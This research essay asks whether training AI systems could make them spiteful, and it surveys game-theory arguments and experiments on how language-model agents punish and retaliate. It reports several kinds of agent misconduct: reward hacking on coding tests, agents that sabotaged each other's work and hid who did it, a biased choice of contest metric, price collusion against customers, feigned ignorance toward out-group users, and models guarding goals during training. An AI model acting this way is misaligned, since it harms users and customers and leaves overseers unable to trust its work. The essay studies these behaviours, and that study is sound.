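Spite can therefore arise through commitment only if opponents can recognise the disposition and do better by giving way to it. Language models can adjust to an opponent during a long exchange, and AI systems might one day inspect each other's code, which would reveal more than people can learn about each other. But a known commitment does not help in a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent's best reply is whatever hurts the committed player most. Spite therefore cannot arise this way in two-player zero-sum games, which dominate current self-play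 research.

Gradient descent also reinforces behaviour differently from natural selection. It usually reinforces an action based on the rewards that follow in the same match, against the opponent as it is at the time. If the opponent takes a thousand matches to learn to yield, a system may lose its stubbornness before it benefits. This route to spite is more plausible if opponents adapt within a match, or if developers compare finished variants after their opponents have adapted.

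In the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, a general preference has an advantage because it removes the need for a separate rule for each game. Training an AI system on many different bargaining games would strengthen the pressure towards such a preference.

### Teams of copies

Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour hostility to outsiders if it ranks groups against each other or makes them compete for scarce resources. Copies of one AI model resemble cloned wasp larvae living in the same caterpillar. Suppose half the agents in an arena are copies of one model and half are copies of another, and developers keep the model whose copies earn more in total. The relatedness of a copy to an outsider is then −1, so an agent that gives up 1 point to make an outsider lose 2 helps its own model survive.

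Self-play between teams does not meet this condition when both teams run the same model, because there is no unrelated agent to harm. The copies oppose each other only because their teams are scored separately. The condition is met more clearly in tournaments between different models, especially if each model controls several agents that can sacrifice themselves for one another.

### A punishment that never happens

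*Grim trigger* is a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once, and then never cooperates again. Macé and colleagues use it to explain how training could leave a harsh disposition uncorrected.

Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings each player 1 unit per round, mutual defection brings nothing, and a lone defector gets 2. After each round, there is a three-quarters chance of another. A partner who defects against grim trigger gains 1 unit immediately but has an expected later loss of 3, so the threat of permanent defection is enough to deter them. Refusing to cooperate for just two rounds would also be enough, since the partner's expected loss would be about 1.3 units.

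Suppose developers train one system that punishes forever and another that punishes for two rounds. As long as their partners always cooperate, neither system ever punishes, and both earn an average of 4 units per match. Training therefore doesn't favor the milder one.

After release, the systems may have much longer relationships with partners who make mistakes. If each round has a 99% chance of leading to another, the milder system's punishment for one accidental defection reduces each side's payoff by about 2 units, while permanent punishment by the other system reduces it by 99.

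Partners in real training sometimes defect, particularly early on, because systems try out different actions. But occasional mistakes may be too weak to correct excessive harshness. If a partner defects by accident in one match out of a thousand, the harsher system loses on average only 0.0017 units more per match than the milder one, out of about 4. Random variation in the results could easily hide this difference.

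A system could follow grim trigger without valuing anyone's loss. But a wish to harm defectors would produce the same behaviour in training and may be easier to learn.

### Learning from people

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of human writing, and developers then refine them with demonstrations and ratings. If the people who provide the demonstrations often retaliate when it does not benefit them, a system could acquire a vengeful goal by imitation, because such a goal may predict their behaviour well. Macé and colleagues also mention the *fixed-pie error*, in which negotiators overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. A system that copied this error might harm its partners without wanting to.

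Learning spite by imitating human writing requires no competition between AI systems, so this route applies to ordinary language models more directly than the evolutionary ones do. Macé and colleagues think a general preference for seriously harming others is rare in humans, while a preference for punishing wrongdoers is ubiquitous. Imitation should therefore produce vengefulness more readily than indiscriminate malice. Human writing also contains ideals of punishment far harsher than deterrence requires, such as the eternal torment of sinners.

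A system might also acquire spite along with other traits. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the word *persona* for a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in human writing. Training that reinforces one trait in a persona may bring out the rest. Spiteful people do tend to have other unpleasant traits. In a sample of 1,261 people, Morten Moshagen and colleagues found in 2018 that spitefulness had a correlation of 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism.

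Training has produced unexpected generalisation of this kind. *Alignment by Socialization* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that models have sometimes become malicious after training only on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

These findings make it plausible that spite could appear without any selection for it, but they don't help much in predicting when it would. The persona explanation also fits competitive training less well than other kinds of training. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it more likely to hold when models learn to follow instructions than when they learn from rewards that a program can check, such as wins in games.

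### Is training really like evolution?

When breeding sites are limited, an animal's neighbours automatically become its rivals, but a neural network has rivals only if its developers make its reward depend on how other systems perform. Most training doesn't do this, so a system gains nothing by harming others. This is a strong objection to using evolutionary models to predict how AI in general will behave, though it does not apply to systems trained against each other.

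The objection that gradient descent involves no reproduction is weaker. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and developers supply all three when they copy and modify their better variants. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using twenty language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their instructions. Agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

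Accuracy reached 94% when the market rewarded it. When the market charged agents for the amount of text they produced, they wrote little and accuracy fell to 10%, although no rule penalised accuracy. The agents had no memory and did not know how the market paid them. Selection on one trait therefore changed another. Spite could spread in the same way if it accompanied a trait developers wanted, such as toughness in bargaining.

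Studies of AI agents under competition have found both deception and cooperation. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents that revised their own strategies in competitive settings drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies remained viable. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied simulated selection to strategies that language models wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neither result is direct evidence about spite.

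Another objection is that a system can become good at winning without wanting to harm anyone, as most chess players do. The benefits *SPIRAL* identifies outside its games are improvements in reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and calculating expected values. These show that training on games affects behaviour elsewhere, but not whether it transfers motives as well as skills. A good test would be to train two otherwise identical systems, one on relative scores and the other on absolute scores, and then see whether they would give up some of their own reward to harm a stranger. Whether relative scoring makes agents more prone to conflict was still an open question in 2025.

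### Would early motives last?

A system might develop a preference for harming rivals early in training and lose it later. In one of two possibilities that Macé and colleagues discuss, the order of training matters a great deal. In that case, a system first develops rough motives that earn reward, and some of these become a lasting goal. Once the system understands that it is in training, it may perform well simply to protect that goal. Developers could then influence the goal only if they could predict both which motives training produces and what those motives become.

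If the order matters little, the final system depends on the score and on which solutions neural networks learn most easily. Removing contests that reward harm could then help if the system comes to pursue something like its training objective. It would not help if networks tend to learn some unrelated goal and behave well only until training ends.

Macé and colleagues reply that preferences should outlast a system's other features, since an agent usually has reason to preserve its own preferences. This applies only once a system has coherent preferences and can protect them. The objection also weakens the original worry, because if later training erases early motives, it erases spite learned in early competitions as well as any kindness that developers tried to instil. Macé and colleagues would abandon the project if, for example, neural networks trained extensively in situations with mixed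 motives never acquired goals that depend on whether others get what they want.

### Possible remedies

Macé and colleagues recommend scoring AI systems on absolute rather than relative performance. In the sabotage example, averaging scores over many partners removes the advantage of doing harm. Giving each variant its own score and then keeping the higher scorer in a match would not be enough, because the saboteur would still win 9 to 7.

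Developers could also add a share *w* of the opponent's score to each system's reward. If the reward is otherwise the margin of victory, sabotage that lowers a system's own score by 1 point and its opponent's by 3 changes the reward by 2 − 3*w*, so it no longer raises the reward once *w* reaches two thirds.

Scoring each system only on its own payoff can still reward a commitment to fight, since the committed fighter's payoff of 4 did not depend on a comparison with its opponent. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest removing training games in which a player does better to back down when the other is aggressive. But AI systems may face such situations when they negotiate for people, and a system that never met them in training would be unprepared.

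Replacing zero-sum games with other tasks would reduce performance, though the evidence suggests the loss might be modest. *GameSmith* reports that its method raised a small model's average score on thirteen benchmarks from 45.5 to 64.9. Learning from a larger model's games against itself added 17 points, and the small model's self-play added only 2.4. Dropping the self-play stage would therefore lose little, but the small model would still learn from examples of competitive play in the first stage. Macé and colleagues make an exception for *debate*, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims.

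To prevent imitation, developers could filter vengeful examples out of the training data and instruct the people who provide demonstrations. This is easier for a few thousand demonstrations than for all human writing. An overly strict filter would also remove examples of reasonable punishment, which AI systems may need in order to deter cheaters.

Adversarial testing addresses the grim-trigger problem more directly. Developers would search for situations that provoke conflict, so that they can see the system carry out threats that were never triggered in training. They would then penalise spiteful responses. To do this they would need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, and Macé and colleagues say that good tests do not yet exist. The money-burning experiments suggest starting with whether a system will pay one unit to destroy one unit of a stranger's earnings when the stranger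 has done nothing and nobody will know. A system that does so has no obvious reason except the harm.

### The risk of being exploited

A less spiteful system may get worse deals. In the game of fighting and yielding, a self-interested system gets nothing against a committed fighter, while the fighter gets 4. If only developers who are careful about human values remove spite from their systems, those systems might lose resources to the others.

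Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other systems may not know how spiteful an opponent is or may have settled on their behaviour beforehand. They also think reducing spite matters most when alignment fails and a system does not share human values, because people then lose less when others exploit the system.

The commitment route requires opponents to notice spite and give way, which seems to conflict with the claim that they react little to it. Both could be true if systems know each other well in training but meet strangers after release. Training would then favour a spiteful preference that no longer deters opponents, so removing it would sacrifice little. If systems can inspect each other after release, the preference would still deter opponents, and removing it would sacrifice more.

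But deterrence does not require a preference for harming others. The system that refused to cooperate for two rounds deterred defection as well as the one that refused forever, and it lost far less when a partner made a mistake. Developers could aim for this limited punishment, though it may not deter an opponent that doubts the threat or gains more from defecting.

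## How AI agents punish, retaliate and fight in experiments

A wish to deter a cheat through limited punishment and a wish to see the cheat suffer can lead to the same choice, and experiments with AI agents seldom distinguish these motives. Researchers have tested agents in many of the games that economists use with people, and have had them compete in debates and on shared tasks. Most of the agents run on large language models, which read the rules as text and reply with a decision. An agent that harms another may value the harm itself or only be pursuing the goal set by its instructions or reward.

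Costly punishment is particularly hard to study in language models. A Warwick student who spent £1.60 on burning other people's money lost real money, but a model that gives up 5 points in a game loses nothing unless it treats points as worth having. It may therefore look generous, stern or spiteful only because points mean little to it. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the model punishes less when it has to give up more points to do so.

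### Punishing unfairness to somebody else

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 agents running on four language models with 1,159 adults. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer who had 10 points could accept the division or give up 0 to 9 of those points to wipe out the divider's earnings. Each game was anonymous and played once, so the observer could gain nothing by punishing.

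All four models punished more often than people did. For three of them, the odds of punishing were 12 to 45 times those for people. People punished more as the division became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more often when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, but their rate of punishment then changed little up to a division of 20 to 10. Price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more as the price rose.

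The agents seem to have applied a rule that shares must be equal, though vengefulness would produce the same jump. Rivalry does not explain it. A divider who split the points equally still had 15, five more than the observer, and punishing would always have put the observer ahead, even when it took the most points and left the observer with 1 and the divider with none. An agent that wanted to come out ahead would therefore have punished equal splits almost as readily as splits of 16 to 14. An agent with a general taste for harm would not have spared fair dividers either.

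Liu and colleagues also had players rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Three of the four models gave more positive ratings after punishing than after accepting an unfair division, as people did. Agents that had to report feelings punished more than agents that did not, and in three models this effect was larger than in people. The ratings do not establish that the models felt anything. People often write about unfairness, anger and punishment together, so a model that learned from their writing might link the three without any aim of its own.

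In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how often six of them contributed in a public goods game, and how often they paid to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with them or with another player.

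| Out of 100 trials | Contributed | Punished as victim | Punished as witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 79 | 100 |

Human victims usually punish more heavily than witnesses. GPT-4o did the reverse, punishing almost every time on someone else's behalf but rarely when it was the victim. An agent seeking revenge should have punished more as a victim than as a witness.

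The two DeepSeek models seldom or never contributed, yet they usually punished others who failed to cooperate. Like the students in sixteen cities, they do not fit the assumption that those who contribute are also those who punish. Each game was run separately, so a model never had to reconcile its own free riding with its punishment of others.

Li and Shirado interpret the lower figures for o1 as withdrawal rather than hostility, because it both helped and punished less. That is reasonable for o1, since an agent that enjoyed harming others would have had no reason to punish less. But the pattern didn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 as a witness and less as a victim, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed in the same way in its reasoning mode.

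### Punishing inside a group

Witnesses in these games could only punish or do nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also let agents reward each other. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and before each round every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

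People in the earlier experiment that inspired this design punished more than they rewarded, with a punishment-to-reward ratio of 1.66. Every model's ratio was below 1, and GPT-4o's was zero. Copies of Llama 3.3 cooperated with very little punishment. Their ratio was 0.06, and they contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed.

The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The ratio for o3-mini rose from 0.22 to 0.71 to 0.88 as the setting went from low to high. The ratio does not show how much an agent punished in total, because it would also rise if the agent punished the same amount but rewarded others less.

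Agents in that experiment could not pursue grudges because their names changed every round. Teo looks for retaliation directly in a June 2026 working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes played the standard public goods game with punishment.

Agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, with a correlation between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size. But among people in the sixteen cities, players who received more punishment went on to do more antisocial punishment. The option to punish also lowered the agents' last-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12 in the human results that Teo uses for comparison.

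Some of the models punished generous players most. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.62 more units of punishment. The figure was 0.54 for the 7-billion model and 0.41 for the 14-billion model, but close to zero for the 3-billion model and −0.25 for the 32-billion model, where low contributors received more punishment. Teo describes the targeting as reflexive because it already appeared in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. The 1.5- and 14-billion models did punish high contributors more in that round, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors more. The targeting also doesn't explain why contributions fell, since they fell most in the 3-billion model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

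The missing retaliation is weak evidence that these models lack a taste for revenge. Teo's printed example of the punishment request lists each member's latest contribution but not the punishment the agent had already received, so an agent that saw only this would not have known of any punishment to avenge. The program that read the agents' replies also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number. Zeros scattered among the real answers would tend to hide a link between punishment received and punishment given, though Teo thinks they barely affect the correlation.

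In Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four models played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. In some groups, agents could exchange messages before choosing. When the shared pot multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what the agents could give, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens.

Larger contributions increase a group's total earnings in such a game, so the fall in earnings must have come from punishment. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, other agents exploited and punished those that announced a wish to cooperate. When the pot multiplied contributions by 4, agents that could send messages contributed everything and earned slightly more than agents that could not. The same models punished heavily or cooperated fully depending on how much they could gain from cooperation, which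 is evidence against a fixed wish to harm.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict in a setting closer to ordinary work. Three copies of one of the company's Claude models were told to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, each found that something kept undoing its work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

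Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised who was responsible. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one refused to go on; truce, where all agreed on a settlement; and runs that never settled.

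Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes their escalation to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

The sabotage had a clear purpose, because no agent could complete its assignment while the others kept reversing its work. In its written reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access, noted that this could harm real colleagues, and weighed that harm against a conflict that would leave the system unusable. Many agents that reached a truce did so after realising that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked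 for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity." An agent that valued the others' losses as an end in themselves would have had little reason to repair the damage.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its choices, so the repairs are better evidence than the explanations. The experiment also could not detect unprovoked harm, because each agent was obstructed before it could attack an innocent agent. The experiment is more like the first-strike game, in which people attacked only when the other side could attack too. If an agent kept attacking after it had secured its own work, that would be a clearer sign of a wish to harm.

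Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust pursued the goal in its instructions by looking for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their original assignments.

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with the same costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agents harmed only their customers, for profit, and did not undercut their rivals as spiteful sellers would have.

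Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their earnings. If one copy responds to obstruction with sabotage, the others are likely to do the same, so a conflict between copies may escalate faster than one between people, some of whom would back down.

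### Debates with only one winner

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents from the start that they were rivals, whereas each agent in the programming conflict had found out about its rivals by accident. Four models from different companies debated factual questions, research questions and persuasive essays. In the competitive version, their instructions described the debate as a zero-sum game in which one agent would win and the others would receive nothing and be removed from the platform.

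A separate model then rated the debaters' writing for flattery, alarmist language, exaggeration and personal attacks. Ma and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for excessive competition. In a third version, a neutral judge commented on the quality of the answers after every round.

| Score for excessive competition | Ordinary debate | Only one winner | Only one winner, with neutral judge |
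|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition also made the debates less useful. The essays' rating for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the debaters drifted off topic. The judge restored some of the essays' accuracy but cut the share of correct answers to the factual questions from 20% to 10%.

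The debaters exaggerated their own merits more than they attacked others, and boasting does not directly harm a rival. As more agents dropped out, the debaters increasingly protected themselves by giving opponents bad marks in the vote on the worst proposal. Both behaviors fit the instructions, under which each agent could survive only if the others failed. Attacking a rival required no sacrifice, so the debates do not show whether agents would have attacked at a loss to themselves.

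After each debate, the models answered questions about it, once as the winner and once as a loser. As losers, they praised the others in more than 90% of cases. As winners, three of the four did so about as often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised the others in 60% of cases. Human winners also punished the losers in the experiment by Jauernig and colleagues, but they did so by destroying money, while Gemini only answered a question.

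### Dispositions that training adds

The debaters competed because they were instructed to, and different instructions would probably have made them less competitive. A disposition trained into a model could be harder to remove. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). They used *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.

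Training on as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires changed the models' behaviour on other measures, in ways that resembled people with these traits. The models also generalised beyond the training items, so they had not simply memorised the answers. This supports the persona explanation of how a model might acquire spite along with other traits.

In a sample of 318 people, Lulla and colleagues identified pleasure at others' suffering, which is close to a spiteful preference, as a central link between the three dark traits. But people high in these traits mostly pursue their own advantage and accept harm to others as a result. In the deception task given to the human participants, a lie raised the liar's earnings and lowered the other person's, so people could have lied out of selfishness. The AI training was also designed to produce dark traits, so it shows that a few examples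 can evoke them, but not that competition would.

Hostility towards outsiders has been harder to train into AI models. In an exploratory project, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B to agree with users who shared its stated taste in fruit and to contradict those who did not. When they switched to philosophy questions and tastes in films, the trained model behaved no differently from the untrained one. Because they changed the subject and the kind of preference together, they could not tell which change had stopped the behaviour from carrying over.

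They also trained the model to help users who shared its taste and to be evasive with those who did not. This behavior carried over weakly to politics. When told that it supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number ending in 5. It did not do this when the description only hinted at the user's party. The researchers based these findings on reading examples and did not measure how often the evasion happened. The model gave up nothing by withholding an answer, so even a strong result would not have shown that it would accept a loss to harm an outsider.

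Agents can also acquire a disposition from summaries of earlier games. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play short prisoner's dilemmas and other games before the public goods game with punishment. After each game, another model summarised its strategic lessons, and the next instructions included the summary. Agents given these summaries earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 212 for agents with no preparation and 251 for agents given neutral advice instead of the summaries.

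Agents given the strategic lessons expected others to betray them in 62% of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined, compared with less than 5% for agents given neutral advice. One agent decided to contribute nothing from the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. The agents had learned this fear from early games. It can cause as much damage as malice but is easier to correct, since replacing a few sentences of advice removed most of it.

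### Learning agents that can punish

Language models are trained on human writing before they play a game, but agents that learn only from reward are not, so their behaviour towards each other must come from the reward, the rules or the learning method. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained such agents in simple simulated worlds. In one, two agents collected coins of two colours. Collecting any coin earned an agent 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other agent's colour reduced the other agent's score by 2.

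Giving agents the option to punish did not reliably help. Agents trained with several standard methods kept taking each other's coins because they never learned that this would bring punishment. Tang and colleagues therefore built punishment into the training. Each agent learns which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. A fixed formula then sets the punishment for those actions in proportion to the harm, and makes it less frequent if the offender doesn't change.

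In the coin world, the fine was 1.1 points and the punisher also paid 1.1, so stealing a coin and suffering the full fine left the thief 0.1 points worse off. Agents trained this way quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone. A similar calculation applies to a public goods game in which five agents can each contribute 1 point to a pot that triples. A contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4, so four others who fine free riders δ each make contributing worthwhile when

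4δ > 0.4

or when the fine exceeds 0.1. In the simulations, every agent contributed once the fine reached 0.3, for every cost of punishing up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, this happened only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

Punishment worked only when agents could tell which actions were harmful. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained judgement of harmful actions with an untrained one, the agents' combined reward in the coin world dropped from 24.6 to almost zero. The rule that reduces useless punishment made hardly any difference when all the agents used it, because they soon had little to punish. It mattered against opponents that always defected, because agents without the rule kept giving up reward to punish them.

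A formula decided when these agents punished, and they learned only to avoid the fines, so they did not learn to want punishment. Two older methods that Tang and colleagues tested come closer to a taste for punishment, because they give an agent an extra reward for punishing. With one of them, both agents in the coin world ended up punishing every action, and neither collected any coins. With the other, agents neglected their tasks and in several worlds did worse than agents trained without the extra reward.

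The two agents punish everything and earn nothing because their designers made punishing valuable in itself. That reward completely explains their behaviour, even though it looks extremely spiteful. The result does show that when a system acquires such a value and another system shares it, both end up with nothing, like the two firms that cared only about the difference in their profits.

### A test for spite

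None of the studies covered here isolates a spiteful preference. A suitable test would adapt the money-burning experiments, in which people give up money to destroy someone else's. Points may mean nothing to a language model, so the test would use credits that agents need for their tasks. Two agents could each receive 10 credits, and each credit would let an agent attempt one problem from its assigned task. An agent that gave up a credit to destroy some of the other's would be less likely to complete its own task. The other agent would have done nothing to provoke this, could not retaliate and would never learn who acted.

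The agent could use a credit on its own task, spend it to destroy one of the other player's credits, spend it to give the other player a credit, or throw it away. Giving and throwing away are controls that would show if an agent puts no value on credits or assumes the experimenter wants it to do something.

| What the agent does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Pays one credit to destroy one, but seldom gives or discards | Spiteful preference |
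| Destroys only when one credit removes several | Wish to get ahead |
| Destroys, gives and discards about equally often | Indifference to credits, or random choice |
| Destroys only when the other agent could attack it | Fear |
| Destroys only after the other agent has taken credits | Retaliation |

Experiments on retaliation need a further stage to separate deterrence from vengefulness. The other agent would take a credit, and the agent being tested would learn that punishment had never changed this opponent's behaviour. An agent that punishes to deter should then stop, as Tang and colleagues' agents largely did by design. An agent that keeps punishing even though it leaves itself worse off probably wants the offender to lose.

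If a model harmed a stranger without provocation in 1% of trials, a test with 100 trials would have a 37% chance of missing it. The test would need about 300 trials to reduce that chance to 5%. Developers who run thousands of copies of a model would want to know about a rate that low.

Wording also matters: Teo found that changing only the name of the sanction changed whom the agents punished. Researchers should repeat the test with several wordings and record unreadable answers separately instead of counting them as zero. They should also embed the test in ordinary work, because language models have probably read about the standard games and may reproduce a textbook answer. Comparing systems trained on relative scores with systems trained on absolute scores would then show whether competition had produced the preference.
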